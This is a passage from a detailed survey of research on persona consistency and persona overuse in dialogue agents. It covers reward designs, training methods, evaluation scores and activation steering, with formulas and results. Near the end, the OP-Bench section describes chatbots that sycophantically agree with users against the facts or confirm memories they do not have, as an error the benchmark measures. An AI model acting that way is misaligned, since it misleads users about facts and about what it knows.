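A rater's harshness is also hard to correct for when they have rated only one bot. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people gave conversational agents higher ratings. With 30 people per bot, a few unusually agreeable ones could noticeably change a bot's average rating.

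### What users complained about

Users' written comments suggest that GOLD's drop in quality was real. Several users said the bot ignored what they had just told it and talked about its persona instead. Some said the conversation felt almost scripted. Users made similar complaints about the other bots, but Shea and Yu describe the problems as particularly bad for GOLD.

In one published conversation, the GOLD bot plays a Catholic nurse who loves pizza, the color purple and the television series *One Tree Hill*. It states all five persona facts in the first three messages after its greeting. When the user asks how often it goes to confession, it answers, "Every time i eat pizza." It mentions pizza in all four of its remaining messages.

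In the other published GOLD conversation, the bot also uses up all five facts in its profile in three messages. It plays a vet living in Florida, and when the user asks what there is to do there, it says there are a lot of drama books to read. A bot that recites its profile this quickly soon has to repeat itself or make something up.

VaRMI didn't entirely prevent this. One VaRMI bot, whose favorite food is ice cream, keeps mentioning it until the user objects. After apologizing and promising to be more careful, the bot replies "What color is the ice cream?" when the user asks what color to wear to a party.

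The original bot was the only one that several users criticized for not representing its persona well enough. In one chat, it says it is a professional musician, then claims it never learned an instrument because its parents were police officers. Contradictions like this can spoil a conversation too, so avoiding them could make a bot more enjoyable. Users also complained about awkward language and sudden changes of topic from all the bots.

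### Why GOLD and VaRMI differed

GOLD and VaRMI used the same rewards and the same human replies, so the reward alone can't explain the difference in quality. One possible cause is how each method weights unexpected words. In Shea and Yu's example about chasing cheetahs, the reply opens with "you must be very fast" and then mentions hunting, which is in the profile. The bot can predict "hunting" partly by copying it from the profile, but the reaction to cheetahs is harder to predict. GOLD would give the reaction less weight, while VaRMI would give both parts full weight. Over thousands of examples, GOLD could teach the bot to state its persona without teaching it to respond to its partner.

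This explanation fits the complaints, but Shea and Yu didn't test it. Pang and He warn that in open-ended dialogue, GOLD may concentrate on a single common response, and they suggest adding a reward for specific replies. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reports that GOLD's output was the most repetitive and least diverse of the text-generation methods compared. However, that paper proposes a competing method, and Pang and He found little difference in the number of distinct words when they used GOLD for summarization.

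The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was also twice as high for VaRMI as for GOLD. Shea and Yu don't report a comparison at the same rate, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the weights.

The trial also lacked a bot that received only extra imitation training on the entailing replies. VaRMI trains on those replies exactly as imitation training would, so some of its gain in quality may have come from additional training on human conversation. But BlenderBot 3's developers had found that further imitation training on PersonaChat led to overfitting, which makes this explanation less likely.

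### The case that consistency improves conversation

Shea and Yu see persona consistency as a key part of good conversation, and they present VaRMI as evidence that training can improve both consistency and conversation quality. The evidence is weak because the gain in quality was small, but it does count against the idea that a consistency reward always makes an agent less engaging. Song and colleagues trained an agent with both consistency and naturalness scores, and it also received slightly better human ratings than agents without a reward.

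Kim and colleagues improved consistency without a reward. As their agent chooses each word, it estimates whether an imaginary listener could pick out its persona from a set of three, and it favors words that would help. Judges rated individual replies for 250 conversations. Average consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, while engagement stayed about the same, going from 2.48 to 2.55 out of 4.

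Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to make an agent consistent at the expense of engagement, for example by having it write boring replies with little variety. They argue that their method avoids this because it favors distinctive words. But one of their examples shows a different problem, a reply that fits the profile but shows no sympathy. When the partner says they are a recovering alcoholic, the agent replies, "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic." Given the same message, the original agent says it is sorry to hear that, then invents a career as a professional athlete.

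Users who are more interested in a bot's persona also tend to rate it higher. *Gunrock* (2019) describes a social bot with a backstory that users could ask about. Among users who asked at least one such question, doubling the number of questions was associated with a rating about 7% higher. The paper suggests that a consistent personality may improve satisfaction, but users who were already enjoying the chat may simply have asked more questions. Gunrock's users also chose to ask about the backstory, whereas Shea and Yu's users complained about persona facts they hadn't asked for.

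In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) compared five dialogue models with and without personas and concluded that personas did not improve conversation quality as expected. Each worker chatted with six bots, including one that gave random, garbled replies to catch careless raters. The researchers adjusted the scores for each worker's own average and spread, which corrects for harsh raters more reliably than Shea and Yu's design could. However, the study tested the value of having a persona, not of sticking to one.

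*When Crowd Meets Persona* (2023) reports a pilot study in which three people played personas and five others chatted with them. High consistency didn't necessarily make a persona interesting or likeable. The users responded better to empathy, such as sharing experiences or showing appreciation, and to an eye-catching character.

Large language models can already follow a persona closely, so the benefit of avoiding contradictions may be smaller for them. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* found that common consistency measures generally scored models highest when they had the full profile, which was also when the models overused it most. The paper warns that persona overuse could undermine users' trust in settings such as counseling and customer service, but its comparison relies on automatic measures.

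The Llama model trained with a multi-turn consistency reward was also rated for engagement by a language model, not by people who had chatted with it.

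## Changes to training meant to prevent repetition

The comparison of GOLD and VaRMI suggests that how repetitive an agent becomes depends on the rest of its training as well as on the consistency reward. Researchers have tried adding terms to the reward, giving the agent more material to draw on, and replacing the reward with a different training signal.

### Adding terms to the reward

To keep their agent from simply repeating its persona facts, Mesgar and colleagues combined the consistency score with three others:

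reward = 0.40 × consistency + 0.16 × topic + 0.22 × fluency + 0.22 × non-repetition

topic = cos(r, m)

fluency = (4 − L) / 4

non-repetition = 1 − (number of repeated words / number of words)

For the topic score, the language model BERT turns each word into a vector, and r and m are the average vectors for the reply and the partner's last message. The cosine is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and lower otherwise. L is the reply's average loss per word under a language model trained on PersonaChat, capped at 4, which was the highest loss among the supervised agent's replies to a set of development conversations.

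The topic score is meant to discourage irrelevant facts, the fluency score to discourage garbled sentences, and the non-repetition score to discourage loops of repeated words. None of these additions is meant to discourage bland replies.

The topic score is the only part of the reward that depends on the partner's message, but it has the smallest weight, 0.16. An irrelevant reply that restates one of four persona facts earns about 0.09 for consistency. To offset that advantage, its topic score would have to be at least 0.56 lower than a relevant reply's (0.16 × 0.56 ≈ 0.09).

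In one published example, the agent plays a gym-goer with short hair and two dogs, and its partner mentions cooking. After training with the combined reward, the agent replies, "i love to cook, i have 2 dogs." Nobody had mentioned dogs, but Mesgar and colleagues present the reply as a success because the number of dogs is right. Its non-repetition score is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, because one of the eight words, the second "i", is a repeat. The score counts only repeats within a reply, so it would still be 0.875 if the agent gave the same reply on every turn.

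### How well the combined reward worked

Mesgar and colleagues chose the weights by trying 30 settings and keeping the one whose replies had the highest F1, a measure of word overlap with human replies. F1 combines the share of the agent's words that match the human reply with the share of the human's words that match the agent's. Word loops lower the first share, so choosing by F1 helps to rule them out.

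Of the 19 settings that used all four scores, 18 had a higher F1 than any agent trained on a single score. It is less certain which exact weights work best. The best setting had an F1 of 20.75, but weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 gave 20.57. With only consistency and fluency in the reward, F1 was 16.37 at weights of 0.70 and 0.30, 19.90 at 0.65 and 0.35, and 16.98 at 0.60 and 0.40. These changes of 0.05 in the weights moved F1 by about three points, so a difference of 0.18 means little.

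The table compares the supervised agent with the same agent after training on the combined reward. The first three rows come from the full validation set. The remaining rows come from seven judges' ratings of replies in 100 conversations.

| Measure | Supervised | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 17.06 | 17.78 |
| Perplexity | 21.31 | 22.64 |
| Repeated words within a reply | 9% | 7% |
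| Judged consistent | 43.71% | 52.71% |
| Judged contradicting | 17.71% | 14.00% |
| Judged neutral | 38.58% | 33.29% |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The classifier found a smaller gain in consistency than the judges did. The share of comparisons it labeled as entailment rose by 3.67 percentage points. (The paper prints this increase as 3.41, which doesn't match its own columns.)

Mesgar and colleagues interpret the drop in neutral replies as a sign that the agent gave fewer generic replies. But they told the judges to label a reply neutral if it contradicted nothing and wasn't relevant to any persona fact. A good question about the partner's cooking would be neutral too, so the agent may have lost some good replies along with the generic ones.

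If every contradiction concerned the persona, about 67% of the trained agent's replies related to its persona, up from 61% before training. Only about half of human replies in PersonaChat relate to the speaker's persona. Different raters produced the human figure under different instructions, but the comparison gives some reason to suspect that the agent talked about itself too much even before training.

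The extra scores may also have made some replies less consistent. Judges labeled the trained agent's reply contradictory in 15% of the cases where they had found the supervised agent's reply consistent. Based on the published rates combined, about two thirds of the contradictions left after training appear to have been new. Mesgar and colleagues suggest that classifier errors may explain them, or that high topic and fluency scores outweighed the consistency score.

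Plausibility combined grammar, coherence and low repetitiveness in one rating, so it can't show whether people noticed less repetition. The judges saw the earlier conversation and could have marked down a reply that repeated something from it, but people had written all the earlier messages. To find out whether the agent mentions its dogs on every turn, the researchers would have had to let it write its side of a whole conversation.

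*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes training on full dialogues. Researchers could add a penalty for repeating earlier turns to this training, but none of the paper's three consistency rewards includes one.

### Giving the agent more to say

An agent with only five persona facts soon runs out of new things to say about itself. In *Like hiking?*, Majumder, Jhamtani and colleagues (2020) gave their agent, COMPAC, many more sentences to draw on by using COMET, a language model trained on everyday events and their likely causes and effects. For example, "I love surfing" suggests that the speaker is adventurous or wants to go to the beach. COMET wrote five sentences for each of nine kinds of cause or effect, or 45 per persona fact and roughly 150 to 250 for a typical profile.

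COMPAC chooses one sentence for each reply, or none at all. The probability of a reply is

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(z | conversation) × p(reply | z, conversation)

where z runs over the original facts, the inferred sentences and an empty option. A small selector network estimates the first probability on the right, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, estimates the second. GPT-2 sees only the chosen sentence and the recent conversation, so it can't add a second persona fact by copying it from the profile.

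PersonaChat doesn't record which persona sentence a worker drew on when writing a reply. During training, a helper network therefore estimates this from the reply, and the selector learns to make similar choices without seeing the reply.

COMPAC is meant to fix both blandness and copying. In one example, the profile describes an animal activist with rainbow hair who goes bird watching, and the partner asks what motivates the agent to work with animals. GPT-2 with the original profile replies that it loves bird-watching, while COMPAC replies that it wants to protect animals "to make a difference in this world".

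The table gives distinct-2 as a percentage, along with perplexity, where lower is better.

| Agent and material | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original facts | 0.11% | 21.46 |
| GPT-2, inferred sentences added | 0.39% | 21.12 |
| COMPAC, original facts | 0.25% | 19.56 |
| COMPAC, paraphrases added | 0.85% | 17.09 |
| COMPAC, inferred sentences added | 1.07% | 16.21 |

Paraphrases alone provided most of the gain in diversity over COMPAC with the original facts. Distinct-2 also rises when a model restates a fact in different words, so the human ratings are better evidence that the inferred sentences helped. Annotators compared replies in 100 conversations and found the version with inferred sentences more engaging than the paraphrase version 81.5% of the time and less engaging 10.5% of the time.

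Annotators also compared COMPAC's replies with the real human ones, and generally found COMPAC's more engaging but less relevant to the conversation. They chose COMPAC's reply as more engaging in 62.1% of comparisons and the human reply in 30.5%. For relevance, they chose the human reply in 54.6% and COMPAC's in 32.8%.

The selector is a likely cause of this. Majumder and colleagues tested it on human replies that Dialogue NLI links to a known persona fact. It picked that fact, or a sentence inferred from it, 37.9% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. The helper network was right 96.4% of the time, but it was given the human reply, which isn't available in a live conversation.

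COMPAC chose the empty option for 44% of replies, so it used its persona about as often as people do. But this option can lead to blandness. When a partner said it was hard to support a family by working at a bar and asked about the agent's situation, COMPAC replied, "I enjoy my life." It did not use its profile, which described a married baseball player who earns a million dollars a year.

An inferred sentence may also be wrong. A fact about short hair led to the claim of being fashionable, which the profile neither supports nor rules out. A consistency reward would give little or no credit for such a claim, so COMPAC's ability to make it is useful, but the agent could later contradict the claim. Majumder and colleagues don't report how often COMPAC's replies contradicted its profile or its earlier claims.

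The tests used single replies to human-written conversations, so they couldn't show whether COMPAC kept choosing the same sentence. COMPAC has no record of its earlier choices and uses only the last four messages. If a partner asked about animals again once the first exchange was no longer among those four, it could give the same answer about making a difference.

### Training on pairs of replies

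PAL, the framework that Li, Liu and colleagues developed, has no separate consistency reward. It trains a model to prefer the human reply over one written by a model that couldn't see the persona. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (H − G))

where H is the increase in the log probability of the human reply since the start of this stage, and G is the same quantity for the generated reply. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

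This change addresses generic replies, because the rejected reply can draw on the profile only by chance. It doesn't explicitly reward entailment, but Li, Liu and colleagues used the C score on separate conversations to decide when to stop training, which favors versions of the model that mention more of the profile.

PAL also trains the model to select the most relevant persona fact, or to answer that none is needed. The model makes this selection first, then writes its reply with any chosen fact highlighted in the prompt.

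The preference training raised both the C score and entropy, which measures diversity. Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that contrasting the pairs was important. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained directly on the human replies instead, entropy was 5.73 and the C score was 0.442, compared with 7.27 and 0.909 for the full method. PAL's entropy was even higher on a Chinese persona dataset, at 7.81, compared with 5.46 for the original model.

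PAL's high C score of 0.909 may itself be a sign of persona overuse. *MoCoRP* reports how a classifier labeled the human replies in a version of PersonaChat, and its counts work out to about 0.55 entailed facts per reply after subtracting contradictions. PAL's score is about two thirds higher, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the two papers used different classifiers and different sets of conversations.

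Human ratings wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the two annotators scored 100 replies for fluency, coherence and persona consistency, but not for engagement or repetition. In the example where Llama tells a vet about its dog Pedro, both annotators gave the reply full marks on all three. GPT-2's shorter reply, "I love florida", got lower marks for coherence and the lowest possible marks for consistency.

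PAL's definition of a good reply may also discourage new content. When GPT-4o mini said it worked on the administrative side of healthcare, Li, Liu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because neither the profile nor the conversation mentioned it, even though it fit the profile. Their main tests, like Mesgar and colleagues', scored one reply at a time after human-written messages, so they couldn't show whether a model would mention Pedro again on its next turn.

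PAL has practical costs too. It requires a generated reply for every preference pair, and selecting a fact adds a step to each turn.

### Learning when a fact is neutral

A consistency reward gives neutral replies a reward of zero. *MoCoRP* instead trains the model to predict, for each persona fact, whether the next reply will entail it, contradict it or be neutral towards it. The targets come from an NLI classifier that is given the human reply. The target is neutral for 84% of the comparisons in the training data, so the model has many chances to learn when to leave a fact out.

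The first version uses BART, a language model from 2019. BART reads the profile and the conversation, predicts a relation for each fact and uses the average of these predictions to guide its first word. The loss is

loss = writing loss + selection loss + 0.1 × relation loss

The writing loss measures how well the model predicts the human reply, and the selection loss measures how well it distinguishes that reply from replies chosen at random. The relation loss measures how far the model's predicted relations are from the classifier's.

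The method for large language models does not change their design. One model drafts a reply, the classifier labels how the draft relates to each fact, and a second model receives those labels and writes the final reply. Both models also receive preference training that favors the human reply over a random one. The method requires training a second model and adds a round of writing and classification to every reply.

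BART's consistency score rose from 15.04 with ordinary training to 15.96 with MoCoRP. These scores appear to be the percentage of reply–fact comparisons that are entailments minus the percentage that are contradictions. If so, the human replies in the training data score only 12.24 (14.08 − 1.84), so BART with ordinary training already talked about its persona more than people do, and MoCoRP widened the gap.

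The three large language models scored higher still, between 16.46 and 18.83, after ordinary training without the classifier's labels. Preference training then raised all three scores, and the first Qwen2 model went from 18.83 to 21.20. Training with the classifier's labels made little difference, and Qwen2's final score was slightly lower with them, at 20.70.

GPT-4o's ratings of 100 replies show a similar pattern. MoCoRP scored 0.49 out of 1 for using the persona, just above the human replies' 0.46. It scored 1.85 for engagement on a scale from 1 to 3, above ordinary BART's 1.74 but below the human replies' 1.93.

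The paper doesn't report a measure of diversity, so it isn't known whether the replies became more or less varied. In one of its examples, though, the method prevented repetition. The agent plays a librarian who has visited Spain and has just said that travel is hard on a librarian's salary. BART repeats that sentence word for word, and an older model mentions Spain again. MoCoRP's reply is "what do you do for fun?"

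A test like this can detect a reply that repeats the earlier sentence, because the conversation contains that sentence. But the researchers chose the example and don't count how often such repetition occurred. And because people wrote the earlier messages, the test can't show whether MoCoRP would ask about fun again two turns later.

### Choosing lines as a set

*TalkMatrix* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2026) compares a character's lines with each other, but it selects from finished lines rather than training a model. The method is meant to produce dialogue for game characters that stays in character without sounding the same in every situation. In the main test, each scenario had six characters and six situations, such as winning a game of chess or falling behind. A large language model wrote 16 candidates for each of the 36 lines, and a program then chose all 36 lines together, one from each set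 of candidates.

The program tries to maximize

score = min(situation diversity, character diversity, character consistency, situation consistency) + typicality

where each term also has a weight. Situation diversity is the average difference in meaning between one character's lines. Character diversity compares different characters in the same situation, while the consistency scores compare each line with the descriptions of the character and the situation. For each score, the program uses the worst result for any character or situation. The typicality term favors lines that resemble the other candidates, which helps to exclude strange ones.

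Mesgar and colleagues add their scores together, so an agent can make up for an irrelevant reply by entailing more persona facts. Using only the lowest score prevents this, because if a character keeps repeating itself, making it more consistent won't raise the result.

A language model scored the results from 0 to 10. Across 25 scenarios, sets chosen at random averaged 5.46 and TalkMatrix's averaged 6.44. Choosing each line separately for its consistency with the character gave 5.48, almost the same as random selection. Without situation diversity, the average was 6.12, so discouraging repetition by the same character seems to have helped a little. Removing character diversity reduced the average more, to 5.36.

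This test could detect repetition across lines, because the judge saw the whole set and Tsutsumi and Jinnai calculated distinct-2 over each character's six lines. Distinct-2 rose only from 0.964 to 0.970, since randomly chosen lines already shared few word pairs. But no people rated the dialogue, and the 36 lines required 576 candidates.

A chatbot can't choose all its lines in advance, because they depend on what its partner says. Tsutsumi and Jinnai also tried choosing the lines for one situation at a time. This is closer to a conversation, because each new line has to fit with those already chosen. This version averaged 6.32, nearly as high as when all the lines were chosen together.

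## When a persona fact belongs in a reply

An agent overuses its persona when it brings in too many persona facts, or ones that don't fit its partner's last message. It underuses its persona when it leaves out a fact that the message calls for.

*PANDA* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2024) gives an example of Mistral, a large language model, overusing persona facts. A nursing student tells it that their three sisters are all nurses. Mistral replies that the sisters must have been an inspiration, which fits, but then adds that it enjoys cooking for its mother and taking its dog Rex for long walks. It would have underused its persona if the student had asked, "do you have any pets?" and it had answered only, "dogs are wonderful!"

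A consistency reward doesn't distinguish either mistake from a good reply, because it ignores the partner's message.

### Measuring overuse by topic

PANDA's measure of overuse draws on two rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: speakers should be relevant, and they should say no more than they need to. A reply breaks the first rule if it uses a persona fact on a topic the partner didn't raise, and the second if it stays on the partner's topic but uses too many persona facts.

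Kim and colleagues sorted the persona facts in PersonaChat into 14 topics, such as family, occupation, food and possessions. GPT-4o identifies which facts appear in the partner's message and which appear in the reply. A program then calculates a score for each topic:

topic score = (mentions in reply / mentions in message) × penalty

The penalty factor is 1 if the reply mentions the topic no more often than the message does. If the reply mentions it x more times, the factor is 1 + ln(x + 1). If the message doesn't mention the topic at all, the factor is x + 1, and a very small number in the denominator prevents division by zero. If z is the average of the topic scores, the final score simplifies to

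overuse = z / (1 + z)

Suppose the partner's message contains one fact about family. A reply with one family fact has z = 1 and scores 0.5. A reply with two has z = 2 × (1 + ln 2) = 3.39 and scores 0.77. A reply with an off-topic fact should score close to 1, because its topic score divides by a very small number. (Mistral's reply about Rex scored only 0.86, so that divisor may be larger in practice than the paper implies.) A reply with no persona facts scores 0, even if the partner asked for one, so this measure can't detect underuse.

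On PersonaChat conversations, ChatGPT, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma had average scores between 0.61 and 0.77, all above 0.5, the score for an exact match. The models overused their personas more when they saw only the partner's last message, and less as the preceding conversation grew longer. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning or self-correction reduced overuse in ChatGPT and Llama 3 but increased it in Mistral and Gemma. Kim and colleagues left a human evaluation of the measure to future work.

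### What models do with facts they don't need

In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim tested whether models choose among the persona facts in their prompt. They gave Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1 the same conversations with four versions of the profile: all of it, none of it, only the facts on the topic of the partner's last message, and those facts plus one unrelated fact. A model that chooses well should give much the same reply with the whole profile as with only the facts on topic.

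The researchers also separated messages that matched at least one persona fact from those that matched none. If the partner talks about a hobby and the profile includes no hobbies, the researchers consider it better to continue the conversation without using the persona.

They measured consistency with the C score, the number of persona facts a reply entails minus the number it contradicts. Dividing this score by the number of facts in the profile gives Mesgar and colleagues' consistency reward with β = 1, if the classifier is certain of every label. The C score is therefore a good guide to what such a reward would encourage. The table gives averages for the four models on PersonaChat.

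| Partner's message | Facts in the prompt | Overuse | C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to persona | None | 0.598 | 0.112 |
| Unrelated to persona | One unrelated fact | 0.822 | 0.517 |
| Unrelated to persona | All | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Related to persona | None | 0.666 | 0.070 |
| Related to persona | Matching facts | 0.753 | 0.622 |
| Related to persona | Matching facts and one unrelated fact | 0.817 | 0.754 |
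| Related to persona | All | 0.859 | 0.868 |

The C score measures how much an agent talks about its persona, so an agent can raise it by doing so at the wrong time. For messages unrelated to the persona, the score was about eight times as high with the whole profile as with no profile, and a single unrelated fact in the prompt raised it by 0.4. For messages related to the persona, the score was also higher with the whole profile than with only the matching facts.

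*Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* found a similar problem with the C score when language models wrote both sides of a conversation. With Ministral-8B, characters whose facts were all negative in tone had a C score of 0.778, compared with 0.595 for positive characters. But they also had a higher share of contradictions (9.9% compared with 5.8%), and GPT-4o rated their conversations as less coherent. Negative characters had a higher share of contradictions in all four models tested, but a better C score in three of them.

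Shin, Lee and Lim's results also show that models can overuse persona facts without a consistency reward. They prompted their models but did no persona training. They suggest that language models learn to satisfy every condition in a prompt and so treat persona facts as instructions, but they didn't test this explanation.

Another likely reason is that the models write much longer replies than the PersonaChat workers, who were limited to 15 words. For related messages, the models' replies averaged 57 tokens without the profile and 70 with the full profile, which leaves room for several facts.

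GPT-4.1, the newest of the four models, was no better than the small open models. When given the whole profile, it scored 0.938 for overuse on unrelated messages, compared with 0.940 for Llama 3.1 and 0.801 for DeepSeek-chat. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may behave differently. On MBTI-S2Conv, a dataset with longer and more detailed personas, average overuse on unrelated messages rose from 0.344 with no profile to 0.616 with the whole profile.

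### Overuse without a persona

A model with no persona still scored 0.598 for persona overuse, partly because the conversation itself can reveal the persona. In PersonaChat, a worker playing the character wrote the agent's earlier messages, so a model can pick up the dog or the job from them. When Llama 3.1 had no profile, all but 504 of its 2,100 replies contained persona content.

The labelling may also be too generous. If a model without a profile mentions a hobby, GPT-4o might match it to a persona fact about a different hobby. The same replies had a C score of only 0.112, which fits this explanation because it suggests that few of them stated a persona fact. But the C score subtracts contradicted facts from entailed ones, so it could also be low because the models guessed wrong about as often as they guessed right.

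The score of 0.598 is therefore better treated as a baseline than as a sign that 60% of the replies overused a persona, and the rise of 0.3 as the effect of adding the profile. For unrelated messages, overuse rose with each addition to the prompt in all four models, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the size of any one score.

### A score that penalizes both errors

Shin, Lee and Lim designed the Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS) to detect underuse as well as overuse. They represent the partner's message and the reply as two sets of topic shares, each adding up to 1. A text that matches none of the persona's topics gets a placeholder topic. The score for one reply is

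PAS = 1 − √[(D(U, M) + D(R, M)) / 2]

where U contains the topic shares of the partner's message, R contains those of the reply, and M is the average of the two. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. For each topic, it multiplies the share in the first set by the logarithm of that share divided by the share in the second set, then adds up the results.

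Suppose the message is entirely about hobbies, and the reply is half about hobbies and half about family. The message has shares of 1 and 0, the reply has 0.5 and 0.5, and their averages are 0.75 and 0.25. With base-2 logarithms,

D(U, M) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415

D(R, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208

PAS = 1 − √[(0.415 + 0.208) / 2] = 0.44

A reply entirely about hobbies would score 1, and one entirely about family would score 0. Dividing the reply equally among hobbies, family and food would give 0.32. (The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but it reports scores as low as 0.049. Natural logarithms couldn't give a score below about 0.17.)

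The overall PAS is the harmonic mean of two averages, one for related messages and one for unrelated ones. An agent that never mentions its persona would score 1 on unrelated messages and 0 on related ones, for an overall score of 0. An agent that recites its profile regardless of the topic would also score badly.

PAS also has limitations. Because it compares shares rather than counts, an agent that answers a remark about one hobby by listing three of its own would still score 1, although PANDA would classify this as an excess. PAS also doesn't account for earlier replies, so an agent could repeat the same fact without penalty whenever its topic came up. Finally, PAS would penalize changes of subject, which the paper acknowledges are sometimes part of a good conversation.

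PAS agrees only weakly with human judgement. Ten students rated how appropriately 500 replies used the persona, with one rating per reply. Their ratings had a statistically significant correlation of 0.093 with PAS and a non-significant correlation of 0.026 with the C score.

A second evaluation used 100 replies, each with ratings from three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. PAS had a correlation of 0.155, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The overuse measure had a correlation of −0.197. A negative value is the right direction here, because a high overuse score is supposed to indicate a worse reply, so this older measure agreed with people at least as well as PAS did. (The C score again showed no clear relation, at −0.054.)

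The raters also disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.155, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Shin, Lee and Lim conclude that appropriate persona use is inherently subjective, though unclear instructions or careless rating could also have lowered the agreement. If it is inherently subjective, no automatic measure could match the ratings closely.

### Training on examples of leaving facts out

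Before these measures existed, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *WHAT, WHEN, and HOW to Ground*, tried to teach a chatbot when to leave facts out. The facts were about the user rather than a character of the chatbot's own. A separate program retrieved a few of them at every turn, so the chatbot had to decide each time whether to use one.

The researchers collected about 13,500 sets of Korean conversations, each containing around four sessions. They allowed the agent at most two personalized replies per session of 10 to 12 turns, so that the model would learn from people who used personal facts sparingly. They then added irrelevant facts to the training examples in two ways:

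- **What to mention:** if the human reply used a fact, the model saw that fact along with several irrelevant ones and had to learn which to choose.
- **When to mention it:** if the human reply used no fact, the model saw only irrelevant facts and had to learn to ignore them all.

The second kind of example directly trains the model to leave facts out, which a consistency reward does not do. The researchers also mixed in ordinary conversations with no user facts. The table shows results for an 18-billion-parameter model as they added each technique. Higher word overlap means the reply borrows more from the user facts, and lower perplexity is better.

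| Training | Word overlap with facts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct fact | 0.28 | 11.4 |
| Irrelevant facts added to personalized replies | 0.15 | 10.97 |
| Replies with only irrelevant facts also added | 0.10 | 9.37 |
| Model also labels each reply as personal or casual | 0.10 | 8.88 |

The model used the facts less and predicted human replies better. Kwon and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing the proportion of examples in which every fact was irrelevant. They warn that too many such examples would stop the model from using personal facts at all. A developer of a commercial service can also control the next reply by choosing the "personal" or "casual" label.

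Human judges still found more problems in the replies that used a persona fact. They considered 16% of the personalized replies from the model without labels not sensible, compared with 3% of its other replies. With labels, the model personalized 29% of its replies instead of 41%, and the judges considered about 14% of the personalized ones not sensible.

In one failure, a user who teaches at an art academy says they need to get ready for a cousin's wedding. The chatbot recalls that the user is busy at weekends and asks whether they are going to the academy today. Both facts are correct but irrelevant to the wedding.

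### Steering a model away from overuse

Shin, Lee and Lim's method, SCONPOS, reduces overuse without retraining the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that appears when the prompt contains unnecessary facts, then subtract it. The method has four steps:

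1. For each training conversation, they prepare one prompt with the whole profile and another with only the facts on the topic of the partner's last message.
2. They run both prompts through the model and record the activations of one layer at the last token, just before the model would begin its reply.
3. They subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences over all the conversations. The result is the steering vector.
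4. When the model later replies to someone, they subtract a multiple of this vector from the activations of the same layer.

For example, if the average difference at one position in the list is 0.2 and the multiple is 5, the program subtracts 1 from the number at that position whenever the model uses the layer. The researchers tried multiples from 1 to 5 and ten layers, and used a separate set of conversations to choose a combination that balanced PAS with similarity to human replies. The middle layers worked best. Too large a multiple disrupted the model's writing, and a negative one increased overuse.

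With Llama 3.1 on PersonaChat, steering reduced overuse from 0.917 to 0.743 and raised PAS from 0.049 to 0.301. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced overuse only to 0.867, and asking it to revise its own reply reduced it to 0.913. An older steering method, which must generate replies before calculating its vector, reduced overuse to 0.830. In one example, the partner asks about knitting, the agent's favorite hobby. The unsteered model also mentions an irrelevant tattoo, while the steered model talks only about knitting.

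The vector appears to capture something more general than the wording of one dataset. A vector calculated from MBTI-S2Conv still reduced Llama's overuse on PersonaChat to 0.811. Repeating the matching facts in the shorter prompts, so that the two versions were about equally long, produced a vector that reduced overuse by a similar amount.

Steering may not preserve the facts a reply needs. For messages related to the persona, it lowered the average overuse of three models from 0.821 to 0.649 but raised PAS only from 0.422 to 0.441. The lower overuse score is close to the 0.646 that the same models averaged on such messages with no profile in the earlier experiment. Steering may therefore have removed many relevant facts along with the irrelevant ones, although the two experiments used different settings to generate replies.

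People preferred the steered replies. Three annotators compared pairs of replies with and without steering, and the majority choice won. On PersonaChat, the steered reply won 76% of comparisons with the ordinary prompt for appropriate persona use and 68% for coherence. With other prompts or on MBTI-S2Conv, it won between 58% and 74%. Each figure comes from only 50 pairs, so the lower ones could be due to chance.

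The method requires access to a model's activations, so developers can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's interface. They also need to find a suitable layer and multiple for each new model. The experiments were all in English. They also scored replies individually, so they don't show whether a steered agent would repeat itself less over a whole conversation.

### Remembering too much about the user

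Chatbots that store memories of their users face the same decision about when to mention a fact. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, study what they call over-personalization, which they divide into three errors:

- **Irrelevance:** the chatbot mentions a personal detail that the question doesn't call for.
- **Repetition:** it gives nearly the same answer to different questions.
- **Sycophancy:** it agrees with the user at the expense of the facts, or confirms a memory that it doesn't have.

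In one irrelevance test, a user who often talks about cooking and kitchen tools asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. A good answer wouldn't mention cooking. Other questions touch on one of the user's interests without being about the user, which makes it harder to tell that the stored memories are irrelevant.

The repetition test consists of several questions about different aspects of one interest. The score is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between the answers, so it can detect a chatbot that keeps returning to the same idea in different words. Distinct-2 would miss that kind of repetition.

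The benchmark contains 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 users. Hu and colleagues tested six language models without memory and with four memory systems. Every memory system lowered the score, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The table gives some of GPT-4o-mini's scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less over-personalization.

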